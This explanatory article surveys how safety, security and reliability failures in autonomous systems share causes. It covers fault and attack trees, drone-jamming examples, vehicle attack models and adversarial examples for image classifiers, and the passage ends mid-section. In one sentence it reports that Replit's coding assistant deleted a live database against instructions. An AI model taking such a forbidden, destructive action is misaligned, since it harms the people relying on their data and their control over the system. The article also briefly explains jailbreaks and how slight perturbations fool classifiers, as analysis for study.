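# Shared causes of safety, security and reliability failures in autonomous systems

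## What the three properties are, and what it means for them to share a cause

An autonomous system is a vehicle, drone, robot or software agent that chooses its actions without step-by-step human direction. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, and programs that use a language model to read a person's email, write code or place orders. Engineers call it a safety failure when such a system hurts somebody by accident, a security failure when an attacker makes it misbehave, and a reliability failure when it stops doing its job.

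Separate professions, each with its own standards and methods, grew up around safety, security and reliability failures. This separation is harmless if the failures have separate origins, but if they often start from the same weak point, three teams may each inspect that point, or each may leave it to the others, when a single repair could prevent all three kinds of failure. This is why there is interest in joint analysis, which examines the properties together in one model or process. Joint analysis is still new. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, surveyed fourteen modelling methods that treat safety and security together, and concluded that the exact nature of the interaction was "still ill-understood".

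### Safety, security and reliability

A system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm, reliable if it consistently does its intended job under given conditions for a stated period, and secure if it withstands people who try to make it fail or misuse it. The first two definitions closely follow the international standards collected in *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025), where safety is "freedom from unacceptable risk". Computer scientists usually divide security into confidentiality (only authorised people can read information), integrity (only authorised people can alter it) and availability (authorised users can access the system when they need it).

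A reliability claim depends on its "stated conditions". Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that such a claim is meaningful only if somebody has defined what counts as a failure, specified the operating conditions and documented the evidence. A high average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, does not meet these requirements. It measures what a system can do rather than how dependably it will perform over months of use. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair goes wrong even though no single part appears to have failed.

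A system can have any one of the three properties without the others. Morozov and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car with an empty battery in a garage, which is safe but useless, and an industrial robot that works next to people without safety sensors, which may be very reliable but is unsafe. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, add a car that is safe in normal traffic but can be hacked remotely, and a medical AI that protects its data well but is unsafe because of its biases. A drone can illustrate all three cases. It is safe but neither secure nor reliable if it sits on a shelf with a flat battery and an unencrypted memory. It is only secure if its controls are well protected but its motor cuts out over playgrounds. It is only reliable if it keeps to its timetable for years but uses an open radio link and cannot detect a person in its path.

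### From fault to failure

Suppose a delivery drone finds its way by satellite positioning, and one day it loses its position. The receiver may have broken. A solar storm may have disturbed the signals on their way down. Or somebody on the ground may have switched on a jammer, a transmitter that drowns the faint satellite signals in noise. (All of these happen to real systems, as failure records show.)

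The vocabulary for describing such a case comes from dependability research, which goes back to a joint committee of computer scientists in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave it the form that Morozov and colleagues still use two decades later. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces when triggered, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that others then see. A failure mode is a particular way of failing. In the drone, the broken receiver is the fault, the flight computer's lack of a valid position is the error, and the drift towards a motorway is the failure.

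Not every fault leads to a failure. Code that mishandles a lost signal stays dormant until a signal is lost. An error can also disappear inside the system if a backup takes over or the computer overwrites the bad value before using it. When an error does make one part fail, that failure becomes a fault for the next part. The receiver stops delivering positions, which is an external fault for the autopilot. The drone then fails to deliver its parcel, which is an external fault for the clinic waiting for it.

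Avižienis and colleagues extend the word "fault" to outside events, so accidents and attacks fit in one scheme. They classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether the fault starts inside or outside the system, whether nature or a human caused it, and whether anyone meant harm. That gives 256 conceivable combinations, of which they judge 31 likely. Solar flares are listed as natural external faults, and an attack is a malicious external fault. The storm and the jammer therefore get into the drone by much the same route, though they differ in who or what is behind them.

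An outside fault can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the outside one in. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intruder to a physical disturbance that gets in because a device lacks shielding. The drone is vulnerable because it depends on one faint signal and has no backup. Stress conditions are circumstances that make failure more likely, such as heat, noise, bad weather and unfamiliar situations. The attack surface is all the points through which an attacker can influence the system. Stress conditions and the attack surface can overlap. In one of Avižienis and colleagues' examples, a person warms a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause memory errors that open a way past the software's security.

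The scheme is a classification that lets an analyst describe accidents and attacks in the same terms, but it does not establish how often the two involve the same weakness. It also defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so someone has to decide how far back to trace the causes. The cause of the jammed drone's crash could be the jammer, the missing fallback, or the manager who refused to pay for one. Two investigators can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether two crashes had the same cause, because they stopped at different points in the chain of causes.

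### Four relations and a locked door

Engineers call two properties coupled if changing one changes the other, for better or worse. A list of four possible relations between safety and security comes from work on industrial control systems. Most later authors have adopted this list, and it also applies to reliability. A door can illustrate all four relations.

Safety and security are antagonistic when a measure that serves one harms the other. A locked door, for example, keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. An electronic lock that releases when the fire alarm sounds lets people escape, but a burglar can set off the alarm and walk in, so the building's security depends on the alarm. This is conditional dependency, where one property holds only if the other does. A steel door that resists both crowbars and flames is an example of mutual reinforcement. The lock on the front door and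 the wiring in the attic illustrate independence, since neither affects the other.

Kolb and colleagues use the locked door as a test piece for the methods they survey, most of which build on fault trees and attack trees, diagrams of how small failures or attack steps combine into large ones. One of their formulations makes the structure of antagonism very plain. Write A for "the door is locked", B for "somebody is trapped in a fire" and C for "a burglar gets in". Then

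P(B | A) > P(B | not A), and P(C | not A) > P(C | A).

The same factor raises one risk as it lowers the other, so antagonism is a kind of shared cause. It is an awkward kind because the obvious repair for either failure makes the other worse.

The conflict between fire safety and security need not be permanent. *Reconciling Fire Safety and Security Requirements for Buildings* (1981) argues that measures against fire and theft often appear contradictory, but that with reasonable rules every conflict should be resolvable. Here, a bar that opens the door from the inside while it stays locked from the outside resolves most of the conflict, which arose because one bolt controlled both entry and exit.

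The relation can also change with time, even when the measure stays the same. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (Arnaboldi and Aspinall, 2022) applies the four relations to the outage of 4 October 2021, when Facebook and its sister services went offline for about six hours. A faulty update got past an automatic check, and a protective procedure then took the company's name servers, which other computers use to find it, off the internet. In Arnaboldi and Aspinall's reconstruction, a security response had shut off remote login, so the engineers who could have fixed the fault from their desks had to reach the machines in person, which is an example of antagonism. If somebody had shut off remote login earlier, nobody could have sent the faulty update, and Arnaboldi and Aspinall count that as reinforcement. Their diagram simplifies a messy event, and they borrowed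 its attack branch from an older example.

### Three claims that sound alike

A shared cause is one condition, component or mechanism that produces failures of more than one of the three properties. People who say they have found one may be claiming any of three things:

- Same trigger: one event or stress condition sets off the failures.
- Same mechanism: one component or internal process produces them, whatever set it off.
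- Same repair: one change cures them all.

It is easy to slide from one claim to another, because each seems to bring the next along. None of them does.

A solar storm can blind the drone's receiver and also garble the radio link to its operator. One trigger then makes two different components fail, and better navigation does not protect the radio link. Avižienis and colleagues note more generally that a single burst of radiation can cause errors in several components at once. The storm and the jammer, by contrast, are different triggers that act through the same mechanism.

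Repairs are more slippery still. Here are three changes an engineer might make to the drone.

| Change | Broken receiver | Solar storm | Jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second receiver of the same type | Helps | No help | No help |
| Navigate by camera and motion sensors when the signal goes | Helps | Helps | Helps, until the attacker fakes the signal instead of drowning it |
| Land at once when the signal goes | Avoids most crashes, loses the delivery | Avoids most crashes, loses the delivery | The same, and the attacker can now ground the drone at will |

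Unlike the storm, the person with the jammer might change methods if the drone acquires a camera. Lin and colleagues illustrate this difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob recomputes it to see whether it matches. An attacker who alters the message can also compute a new checksum, so Bob doesn't notice the change. Alice needs a code computed with a secret key that only she and Bob hold to protect against the attacker. In both cases, the weakness is that Bob would otherwise accept an altered message, but the fix for accidents doesn't work against attacks.

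The reverse works better here, because the keyed code that guards against attackers also catches ordinary noise. But defending against attackers doesn't always protect against accidents, as the locked door example shows.

### Correlation is a poor guide

The natural way to look for shared causes is to see whether failures occur together. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of joint failure. In common mode failures, systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software design. In common cause failures, one underlying problem, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, disables several systems at almost the same time. Pan and colleagues report the same problem among software agents that run on the same language model. Two independent checkers that each miss one mistake in a hundred would both miss one in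 ten thousand, but if they run on the same model, they may both miss much closer to one in a hundred.

But failures can be correlated without sharing a cause. One reason is exposure. A drone that flies ten times as many hours will tend to meet ten times as many jammers and wear out ten times as many bearings, so raw counts of both problems will rise together. Pan and colleagues note that records seldom include exposure, whether in miles, task-hours or calls to a tool, so the counts can't be read as rates. One failure may also lead to the other, as when a drone comes down in a field with a dead motor and a passer-by takes it home and reads its memory. Finally, two suppliers can independently forget to handle a lost signal, and their products will fail alike. Avižienis and colleagues allow for such coincidences, especially with omissions.

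A shared cause can also leave no correlation between the failures it produces. Suppose that over its working life every drone in a fleet has a one-in-ten chance of losing its signal to a storm and, independently, a one-in-ten chance of losing it to a jammer. No drone has a fallback, so each lost signal means a failure. Then 10% fail in a storm at some point, 10% fail near a jammer, and 1% do both, which is what two unrelated problems would give (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Both kinds of failure depend on the missing fallback, but it creates no correlation between them because every drone lacks one.

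If half the fleet is then fitted with a fallback that prevents both kinds of failure, the two rates drop to 5% each, and 0.5% of the drones fail both ways, twice the 0.25% that independence predicts. The correlation appears because only some of the drones now have the fallback, even though the mechanism is unchanged.

Opposing effects can also hide a shared cause. The lock by itself increases deaths by fire and reduces burglaries, but if old buildings in poor districts suffer more of both, the two tendencies may cancel out. For a related reason, Kolb and colleagues add a requirement to the usual condition for independence, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Neither event may reinforce the other, because reinforcing events can satisfy the equation.

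### Judging from outside and from inside

An investigator's access to the system determines which of the three claims they can support. Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's state into an external part, which users can perceive where they receive the service, and an internal part, which they cannot. A black-box investigation uses only the system's inputs and outputs. A white-box investigation also uses its code, internal states, training data or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training).

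A drone with a broken receiver and a drone near a jammer may behave identically from the outside. An investigator can still use black-box tests to support the same-trigger claim, by applying one stress condition and watching several properties fail, or the same-repair claim, by making one change and measuring all three properties again. These tests give only indirect evidence about the mechanism and miss dormant faults, so finding either directly requires white-box work, which involves opening the drone. White-box work can reveal a shared weak component, but it doesn't show how often storms or jammers reach that component in the field.

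McDermid and colleagues observe that traditional safety engineering requires seeing the design, so developers do much of the analysis themselves, under independent scrutiny. Someone testing a language model through its public interface can see only the prompts and the answers.

### What "safety" means to different people

McDermid and colleagues also describe two ways the word "safety" is used. Vehicle and robot engineers assess a system in the setting where it will be used. A humanoid robot, for example, poses different risks in a care home, among frail people who move unpredictably, than in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff. People who assess the most capable language models do so before anyone has chosen a use for the model, and ask whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

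In tests of language models, "safety" often means only that the model refuses harmful requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from how much damage an agent does when it fails at a legitimate task. The paper cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database against instructions. A refusal test would not have detected this failure, because nobody had made a harmful request.

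The definitions also differ on which property includes which. Rabanser and colleagues make safety one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. They use safety narrowly, to mean limits on how bad a failure can get, and leave attacks out. The network equipment company Cisco (2025) instead makes reliable behaviour part of AI safety. Pan and colleagues define reliability most broadly, counting unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use as reliability failures and including adversarial conditions among the operating conditions. Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent, with unintended harm under safety and deliberate attack under security.

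These choices can settle the question of shared causes before anyone has gathered evidence. If every successful attack is by definition a reliability failure, security and reliability failures trivially share causes. The same problem is harder to see in language-model tests. A "safety" score may record how often a model refuses harmful requests, and a "security" score how often it refuses the same requests when they are written as jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The two scores could rise and fall together because both measure refusal. An engineer who wants to know about accidents would have to measure them separately.

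## Formal models that combine accidental failures and attacks

Bell Labs introduced the fault tree in 1961 to study how ballistic missiles might fail. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the attack tree to 1991, when a researcher named Weiss adapted reliability engineers' fault trees to describe how someone could take over a computer.

Because fault trees and attack trees share an origin, engineers can combine them in one model. They can then ask how much of a drone's risk comes from breakdowns and how much from attackers, and which repair would reduce both. Combining the diagrams is straightforward, but problems arise when engineers add numerical values.

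### How the trees work

A fault tree starts with the event that engineers want to prevent, called the top event. For the delivery drone, this might be "the drone loses its position". Below it, they write the events that could cause it and connect them with gates. An OR gate passes the failure upwards if any event beneath it happens, while an AND gate does so only if all of them happen. The engineers keep breaking events down until they reach the leaves, which are simple enough to estimate directly, such as the failure of one component.

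Suppose the drone now carries two satellite receivers, A and B, and needs only one of them. Its tree comes to this:

position lost = (A breaks AND B breaks) OR solar storm OR jammer

A minimal cut set is a combination of leaves that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree's three minimal cut sets are {A breaks, B breaks}, {solar storm} and {jammer}. Engineers usually look at the shortest sets first, because a set with one member means that a single event can make the system fail. Finding the sets requires only logic, with no probabilities.

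An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and individual attack steps as leaves. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, show that attack trees and fault trees are mathematically identical if they contain only AND and OR gates. Their example is a wooden gate. It breaks if the planks rot, or if the hinges are iron, the air is humid and enough time passes. A burglar can get through it by cracking the planks, or by using a crowbar and enough strength to dislodge hinges made of a fragile alloy. Both trees have the form "a OR (b AND c AND d)" and the same minimal cut sets.

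### One gate, two answers

Take an OR gate over two independent routes to failure, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. In a fault tree, the engineer adds the two and subtracts the overlap, so as not to count the cases where both happen twice:

0.1 + 0.2 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.28

Fault trees and attack trees usually treat OR gates differently. In a fault tree, the gate gives the probability that at least one of its input events occurs, usually assuming the events are independent. In an attack tree, it usually takes the larger of the input probabilities, because an attacker picks the better route, as a burglar would when choosing between a window and a door. Budde and colleagues work through a small tree whose top event has a probability of 0.455 under the fault-tree rule and 0.35 under the attack-tree rule, and they criticize many reviews for overlooking the difference.

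Both answers are correct, but for different attackers. The probability of success is 0.2 for an attacker who gets one try and 0.28 for one who can try the window after failing at the door, provided the routes are independent. The attack-tree rule therefore depends on an assumption about how attackers behave, which anyone reading the result needs to know.

Time and cost need separate rules as well. Two components wear out in parallel, so the usual fault-tree rule takes the expected time until both have failed to be the longer of their two lifetimes. A lone burglar who has to switch off the alarm and then silence the dog needs the sum of the two times. If one attack step costs €3 and another €7, an OR gate over them costs the attacker €3 and an AND gate costs €10.

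An OR gate that combines accidents and attacks needs a rule for calculating its probability. Arnaboldi and Aspinall acknowledge this problem in their combined diagrams and leave most of it for later work. The choice of rule changes the result even in a small example. Suppose a system can fail by accident with probability 0.1, and an attacker has two routes that succeed with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. The fault-tree rule gives 0.352 for the whole gate, and the attack-tree rule gives 0.2. Selecting the attacker's best route first and then combining it with the accident gives 0.28. This last calculation seems the most sensible for an attacker with one try, but the diagram doesn't specify it.

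### Ways of joining them

The simplest method keeps the fault tree and attaches attack trees to its leaves. "Receiver A gives no position" may happen because the receiver broke or because somebody carried out the steps in the attack tree below it. This works if the attacker wants the accident, but Kolb and colleagues point out that attackers often want something else and use the safety fault as a step towards it, like a burglar who sets off the fire alarm. The tree also models influence only from attack to accident, so it cannot represent a passer-by reading the memory of a drone that crashed by accident.

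*Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017) introduced a fuller combination, in which component failures and attack steps can appear anywhere in the tree. Attack-fault trees also have gates for spare parts and for steps that must happen in order. Another gate, for functional dependency, makes one event trigger several others, so it can represent a shared cause, such as a jammer that silences both receivers at once. Software tools now support this kind of work. One example is the SAFT-GT toolchain, which *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) presents.

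Boolean-driven Markov processes (BDMPs) replace each on-off leaf of the tree with a process that moves between states. A receiver goes from working to failed at a rate λ, and repair brings it back at a rate μ. If it fails on average once in 1,000 hours and takes 10 hours to repair, it is out of service for λ/(λ + μ), or about 1%, of the time. An attack step has its own states: idle, active and successful. Triggers let an event in one part of the tree change the state of another part, so the failure of a backup can move an attack step from idle to active. An engineer can then calculate the average time until an attack succeeds and list the most likely sequences of events. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* applies this method to a pipeline and ranks the risks that could end in an accident, whether they begin with a breakdown or an attack.

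### Two receivers and a jammer

Suppose each of the drone's two receivers fails on one flight in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one flight in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

But the receivers may come from the same bad batch, run the same faulty software or sit in the same leaking case. Reliability engineers call the fraction of a receiver's failures that affect both at once the beta factor. If each receiver fails on one flight in 1,000 and the beta factor is a tenth, the drone loses both on about one flight in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.001). That is a hundred times as often as if the receivers failed independently, although each is as reliable as before. A jammer might also silence both receivers on one flight in 1,000.

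| What silences both receivers | How often | Effect of adding a third receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Separate breakdowns | 1 flight in 1,000,000 | Falls to 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| One fault that strikes every receiver | 1 flight in 10,000 | None |
| Jammer | 1 flight in 1,000 | None |

Jamming accounts for about 90% of the total. A team that considered only breakdowns might buy the third receiver and gain almost nothing from it.

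A camera that takes over navigation when the satellite signal is lost is a better purchase. If it fails independently on one flight in 100, the drone loses its position on about one flight in 90,000. The camera helps with all three problems because it enters the tree above the point where they combine into "no satellite position". Finding places where one safeguard covers several problems is probably the best practical reason for drawing a joint tree.

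### The attacker who waits for fog

The figure of one flight in 90,000 depends on the words "independently of everything else". Suppose the camera fails because of fog, and there is fog on one flight in 100. Write F for fog and J for jamming. Then

P(F and J) = P(F) × P(J | F)

If the jammer operates on one flight in 1,000 regardless of the weather, P(J | F) is 0.001, and jamming and fog coincide on one flight in 100,000. But an attacker can observe the weather. One who jams just as many flights, but only in fog, raises P(J | F) to 0.1, and the drone loses its position on one flight in 1,000. The risk from jamming is then a hundred times higher, even though jamming and fog are no more frequent and the drone has no new weakness.

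The tree is still correct, since {jammer, fog} is a cut set whether or not the two events are independent, but multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong result. Kolb and colleagues note that fault trees and attack trees assume by definition that all leaves are statistically independent. This is a fair approximation for bearings and circuit boards, but a poor one for an attacker who can choose when to act.

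Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, includes the attacker's knowledge in the model. In the worked example, a system shuts down if either of its two components fails. A component fails only if it has an accidental fault (probability 0.5) and the attacker also spends 10 units attacking it. An attacker who must choose in advance can spend 10 units to attack one component and succeed 50% of the time, or spend 20 to attack both and succeed 75% of the time.

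An attacker who can see the faults first has the same 75% chance of success at a much lower cost. If neither component has a fault, the attacker does nothing. Otherwise, the attacker targets one faulty component at a cost of 10, so the average cost is 7.5. Even this small system allows 256 plans, because the attacker can choose among four combinations of attacks for each of four patterns of faults.

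Broadcasting its faults makes a machine easier to maintain but also cheaper to attack. In this example, hiding the faults from the attacker would double the maximum cost of a 75% chance of success.

### Accident and attack as loss of control

Some engineers doubt that an analysis should start with fault trees. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the theory that accidents result from inadequate control over a process, whether or not any component has failed. Its extension, STPA-Sec, applies the same idea to attacks.

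For the drone, the analyst would begin with a loss to avoid, such as hitting a person, and turn it into a constraint that the drone must not fly over people without knowing where it is. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls the drone and what information comes back. The autopilot commands the motors, and the receivers send the autopilot the drone's position. Next, the analyst looks for commands that would break the constraint because they come too early, too late, in the wrong order or not at all, such as "fly forward while the position is out of date". Finally, the analyst lists the possible causes of that command, with the broken receiver, the storm and the jammer on the same list.

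An attacker can also send the drone a convincing false signal. The receivers and autopilot then work as designed, but the drone flies to the wrong place. An engineer who builds a fault tree by asking which parts could break may never think of this. The camera helps only if the autopilot constantly compares it with the satellite signal.

Kolb and colleagues found that the method was still manual, required experts, and was not designed to record how safety and security affect each other, though an analysis may reveal conflicts between them. STPA alone gives no probabilities, so it cannot be used to decide whether the camera is worth its price. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) cites an attempt to add probabilities by joining a variant of STPA to a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others.

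STPA also counts every accident and every successful attack as a loss of control, so they all share a common cause by definition. It is more useful to identify a specific command or piece of feedback that both an accident and an attacker can corrupt.

### Do attacks have a frequency?

A manufacturer can measure how often receivers fail by testing thousands of them, but nobody can measure the probability of an attack this way, because attackers act for reasons and change their behaviour when the target changes. Budde and colleagues say that the probabilities of basic attack steps are "very hard to know", partly because undiscovered vulnerabilities may raise them. If they are right, the drone example's figure of one jammed flight in 1,000 is invented, and adding it to a measured failure rate gives a total that means very little, even though it looks scientific.

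This is a serious objection to any single accident rate that includes targeted attacks. It is a weaker objection to the rest of the analysis, because some hostile interference isn't aimed at the drone. A lorry driver who uses a jammer to hide from an employer's tracking system will also jam any receiver nearby, and an operator could count how often this happens along a route, just as they could count foggy days.

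An engineer can also calculate how common an attack must be to matter more than accidental failures. In the drone example, jamming matters more than shared hardware faults if it affects more than one flight in 10,000. The engineer then only has to judge whether jamming is more common than that, which is far easier than estimating its rate. Engineers can identify cut sets without knowing any rates. For example, a single jammer can defeat the two-receiver drone, which is worth knowing even if nobody has tried it yet.

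Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg instead gives accidental faults a probability and attacks a cost. The resulting curve shows how much an attacker must spend for each chance of success. Costs are easier to estimate than intentions because equipment such as jammers has a price. But a regulator can't get the expected number of crashes per year from the curve, because that also depends on whether anyone will pay for an attack. The objection seems right to that extent: accidents and targeted attacks can share a diagram, but their numbers shouldn't be added up as if they were the same kind of thing.

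### What fourteen methods leave out

Kolb and colleagues searched the literature up to 2020 and tried to model the locked door example in each of the fourteen methods they found. Only five could represent all four relations between safety and security.

None of the fourteen had introduced a construct specifically for the interaction. They merged existing safety and security notations and kept their gates and measures, such as mean time to failure. This matters most for antagonism, because in a tree with only AND and OR gates, an extra failure can never make things better. Such a tree cannot show that an unlocked door both helps the burglar and saves the residents. Analysts can add a NOT gate, or set the parameters of two leaves so that they exclude each other, a trick that Kolb and colleagues call "somewhat artificial".

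Their own attempt with Event-B, a method for developing provably correct systems, shows that formal modelling can expose assumptions an engineer might otherwise rely on for years without noticing. They wrote one rule that the door must open in a fire and another that it must stay shut during a burglary. The model could satisfy both rules only if they added the condition that a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time.

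It is hard to tell how much the missing constructs matter in practice, because the methods have been tested so little. The largest tree in the survey's comparison of case studies modelled an oil pipeline and had 24 gates. Large case studies exist for safety and for security separately, but Kolb and colleagues found none that treated them together.

### A satellite ground station

More recently, Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025) modelled a cloud service that satellite operators use to send commands to their satellites and receive data, offered by the Argentine company Ascentio Technologies. The tree in their paper, *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, includes defences as well as failures and attacks. An extra gate lets a defence stop an event from spreading up the tree, and the defence can itself fail. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense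 Trees* (2025) applies the same kind of tree to smart-grid and aerospace cases.

Soltani and colleagues list 22 cut sets for the top event, a failure to handle commands and data correctly. Six have no effective defence, and in five of those a single event is enough to cause the failure. One defence removes ten cut sets, but each of those ten needs two events to happen together, so closing one of the undefended single-event routes might do more good. The study gives no probabilities for deciding between them.

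Its best evidence for joint analysis is a defence labelled TSA, which blocks an accidental software bug on its own but needs a second defence to block an attack labelled SCA. This is a modest example of one defence serving both safety and security, at least under the tree's assumptions.

Soltani and colleagues give a second example that is flawed. They highlight a cut set that mixes accidental and malicious events, consisting of a password, a username and an event labelled HE. Their table also lists HE as a cut set on its own. If HE is enough by itself, the larger set is not minimal, because the password and username are unnecessary, and HE could still cause the top event despite the multi-factor authentication they propose.

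### Cars under attack

*Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks* (Kosari, Popov and Roy, 2023) presents a probabilistic model of a self-driving car. The car meets about 197 road hazards an hour and at first overlooks 5% of them. A safety monitor, an independent device that can stop the car, prevents most hazards from turning into accidents. Attacks occur about once every ten hours, and half succeed. A successful attack multiplies one of the car's ordinary failure parameters, usually by ten, so in the model attacks work by making accidental failures more common.

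In the baseline, the probability of an accident within 100 hours was about 0.4%. Compromising the safety monitor raised it to 14%. Each of the other four kinds of attack hardly changed it on its own, but all five together raised it above 90%. Kosari and colleagues explain that an attack on one part usually leaves other barriers in place, while a combined attack removes them all.

The baseline looks wrong, however. The published risk grows from 0.42% after 100 hours to only 0.79% after 9,100 hours, although a car with a constant accident rate would accumulate risk roughly in proportion to its time on the road. The figures closely fit a model in which attacks still happen and a compromised car cannot crash. Kosari and colleagues say they started with all the attack multipliers at zero, which could explain the fit, because a multiplier of one would have left the car unchanged. If so, a car that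 nobody attacks has about a 2% chance of an accident in 100 hours, and compromising the monitor makes it about seven times as dangerous, not more than thirty times as the published figures suggest. This would also explain why four of the attacks seemed harmless.

A more general point in the same paper holds despite this problem. Safety engineers often examine one failure at a time because independent failures seldom coincide. But an attacker can make them coincide, so weaknesses that are each negligible alone may still be dangerous together. Kosari and colleagues say that their values for the rate and success of attacks are "not based on any empirical data".

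Li and colleagues model the link between faults and attacks more directly, using a copula, a function that combines two separate probabilities into a joint one, with a parameter for how strongly the two are linked. For a new driver-assistance unit over 200 hours, they put the probability of an accidental failure at 5.9% and of a successful attack at 44.1%. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 2.6%. It rises to 5.4% with a strong positive link (a parameter of 0.65) and falls to 0.2% with an equally strong negative one.

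The joint risk thus varies 27-fold while the two separate risks stay the same, entirely because of a parameter that Li and colleagues chose. They prove that the joint risk increases with this parameter. The proof shows what would follow if faults and attacks were linked, but it is not evidence that they are. The same is true of the functional-dependency gate in an attack-fault tree and the multipliers in the model by Kosari and colleagues. A model can show that a link would matter a great deal, which is a good reason to look for one, but establishing that the link exists requires observing it in real systems.

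Even the estimates of the separate risks are poorly supported. Li and colleagues fitted their attack rate to a hacking contest in which 48 teams made more than 161,000 attempts on driver-assistance systems in 56 hours, all unsuccessful. They nevertheless set the initial chance of success at 3 in 100,000 per attempt, which would predict about five successes in the contest. They could not fit the link between the two risks to data because they found no dataset that recorded attacks and faults occurring together in the same component.

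## Whether weakness to random noise and weakness to attack are the same weakness in image classifiers

Image classifiers are good for testing whether accidental failures and attacks are linked, because researchers can apply random noise and a deliberate attack to the same picture and measure the effect of each. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to a category such as "dog" or "stop sign". Cars, drones and robots use similar networks to interpret camera images.

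A natural corruption is an unplanned degradation of a picture, such as blur, fog or sensor noise. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Corruptions are a problem for reliability and safety, and adversarial examples are a problem for security. The main dispute over whether errors on both result from the same weakness took place in 2019 and 2020 and involved networks that are small by 2026 standards.

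### The error set

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Altering the picture moves the point by a distance equal to the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the numbers.

The strongest mathematical case for a shared weakness comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Noise and attacks can both move a picture into the error set, which contains every point that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted picture lands outside the error set, so it depends on how much of the surrounding space the set fills. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean picture lies further than a chosen distance from the nearest error. Ford and colleagues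 asked how closely the amount of error around a picture is related to the distance to the nearest error.

### From an error rate to a distance

In the simplest case, the classifier is linear, so the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Let d be the distance from a clean picture to this boundary. Gaussian noise changes each of the picture's 3,072 numbers by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

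Only movement straight towards the boundary can cause an error. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so this movement also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the picture has. The classifier makes an error when the movement exceeds d. The share of noisy copies that it gets wrong is therefore

μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a variable with a standard bell curve falls below t. Solving for d gives

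d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose σ is 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the clean picture. A typical noisy copy is much further away, at σ√n = 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54.

An attacker therefore needs a change only about 1/24 as long as the random one. Spread evenly over the picture, the attacker's change would shift each number by about 0.004, or roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

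This gap comes from the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error. In 3,072 dimensions, almost none of the noise moves the image toward the error, while an attacker can make the whole change in that direction.

### What holds for every classifier

The boundaries of neural networks are curved. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived bounds that connect random noise to worst-case noise and depend on the curvature. Ford and colleagues later used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to derive a result that holds for a boundary of any shape.

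The oldest theorem of this family is about fences: of all fields with a given area, a circular one needs the shortest fence. The Gaussian version compares all error sets that contain the same share μ of noisy copies, and finds the one with the fewest noisy copies close to it. The answer is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For any error set and any distance ε,

P(a noisy copy lies within ε of an error) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

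If μ is below one half, the right-hand side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as in the linear case. At least half of the noisy copies must lie within that distance of an error, whatever the classifier's design or training. With the numbers above, if a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

However, the theorem is about distances from noisy copies, while an attacker usually starts from a clean picture. A classifier that made errors only on pictures more than about 5.7 away from the clean one would also get about 1% of noisy copies wrong. The theorem would hold for it, but nobody could fool it with a small change to the clean picture. Experiments are needed to show whether real classifiers resemble this one or the linear one.

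### How close real classifiers came

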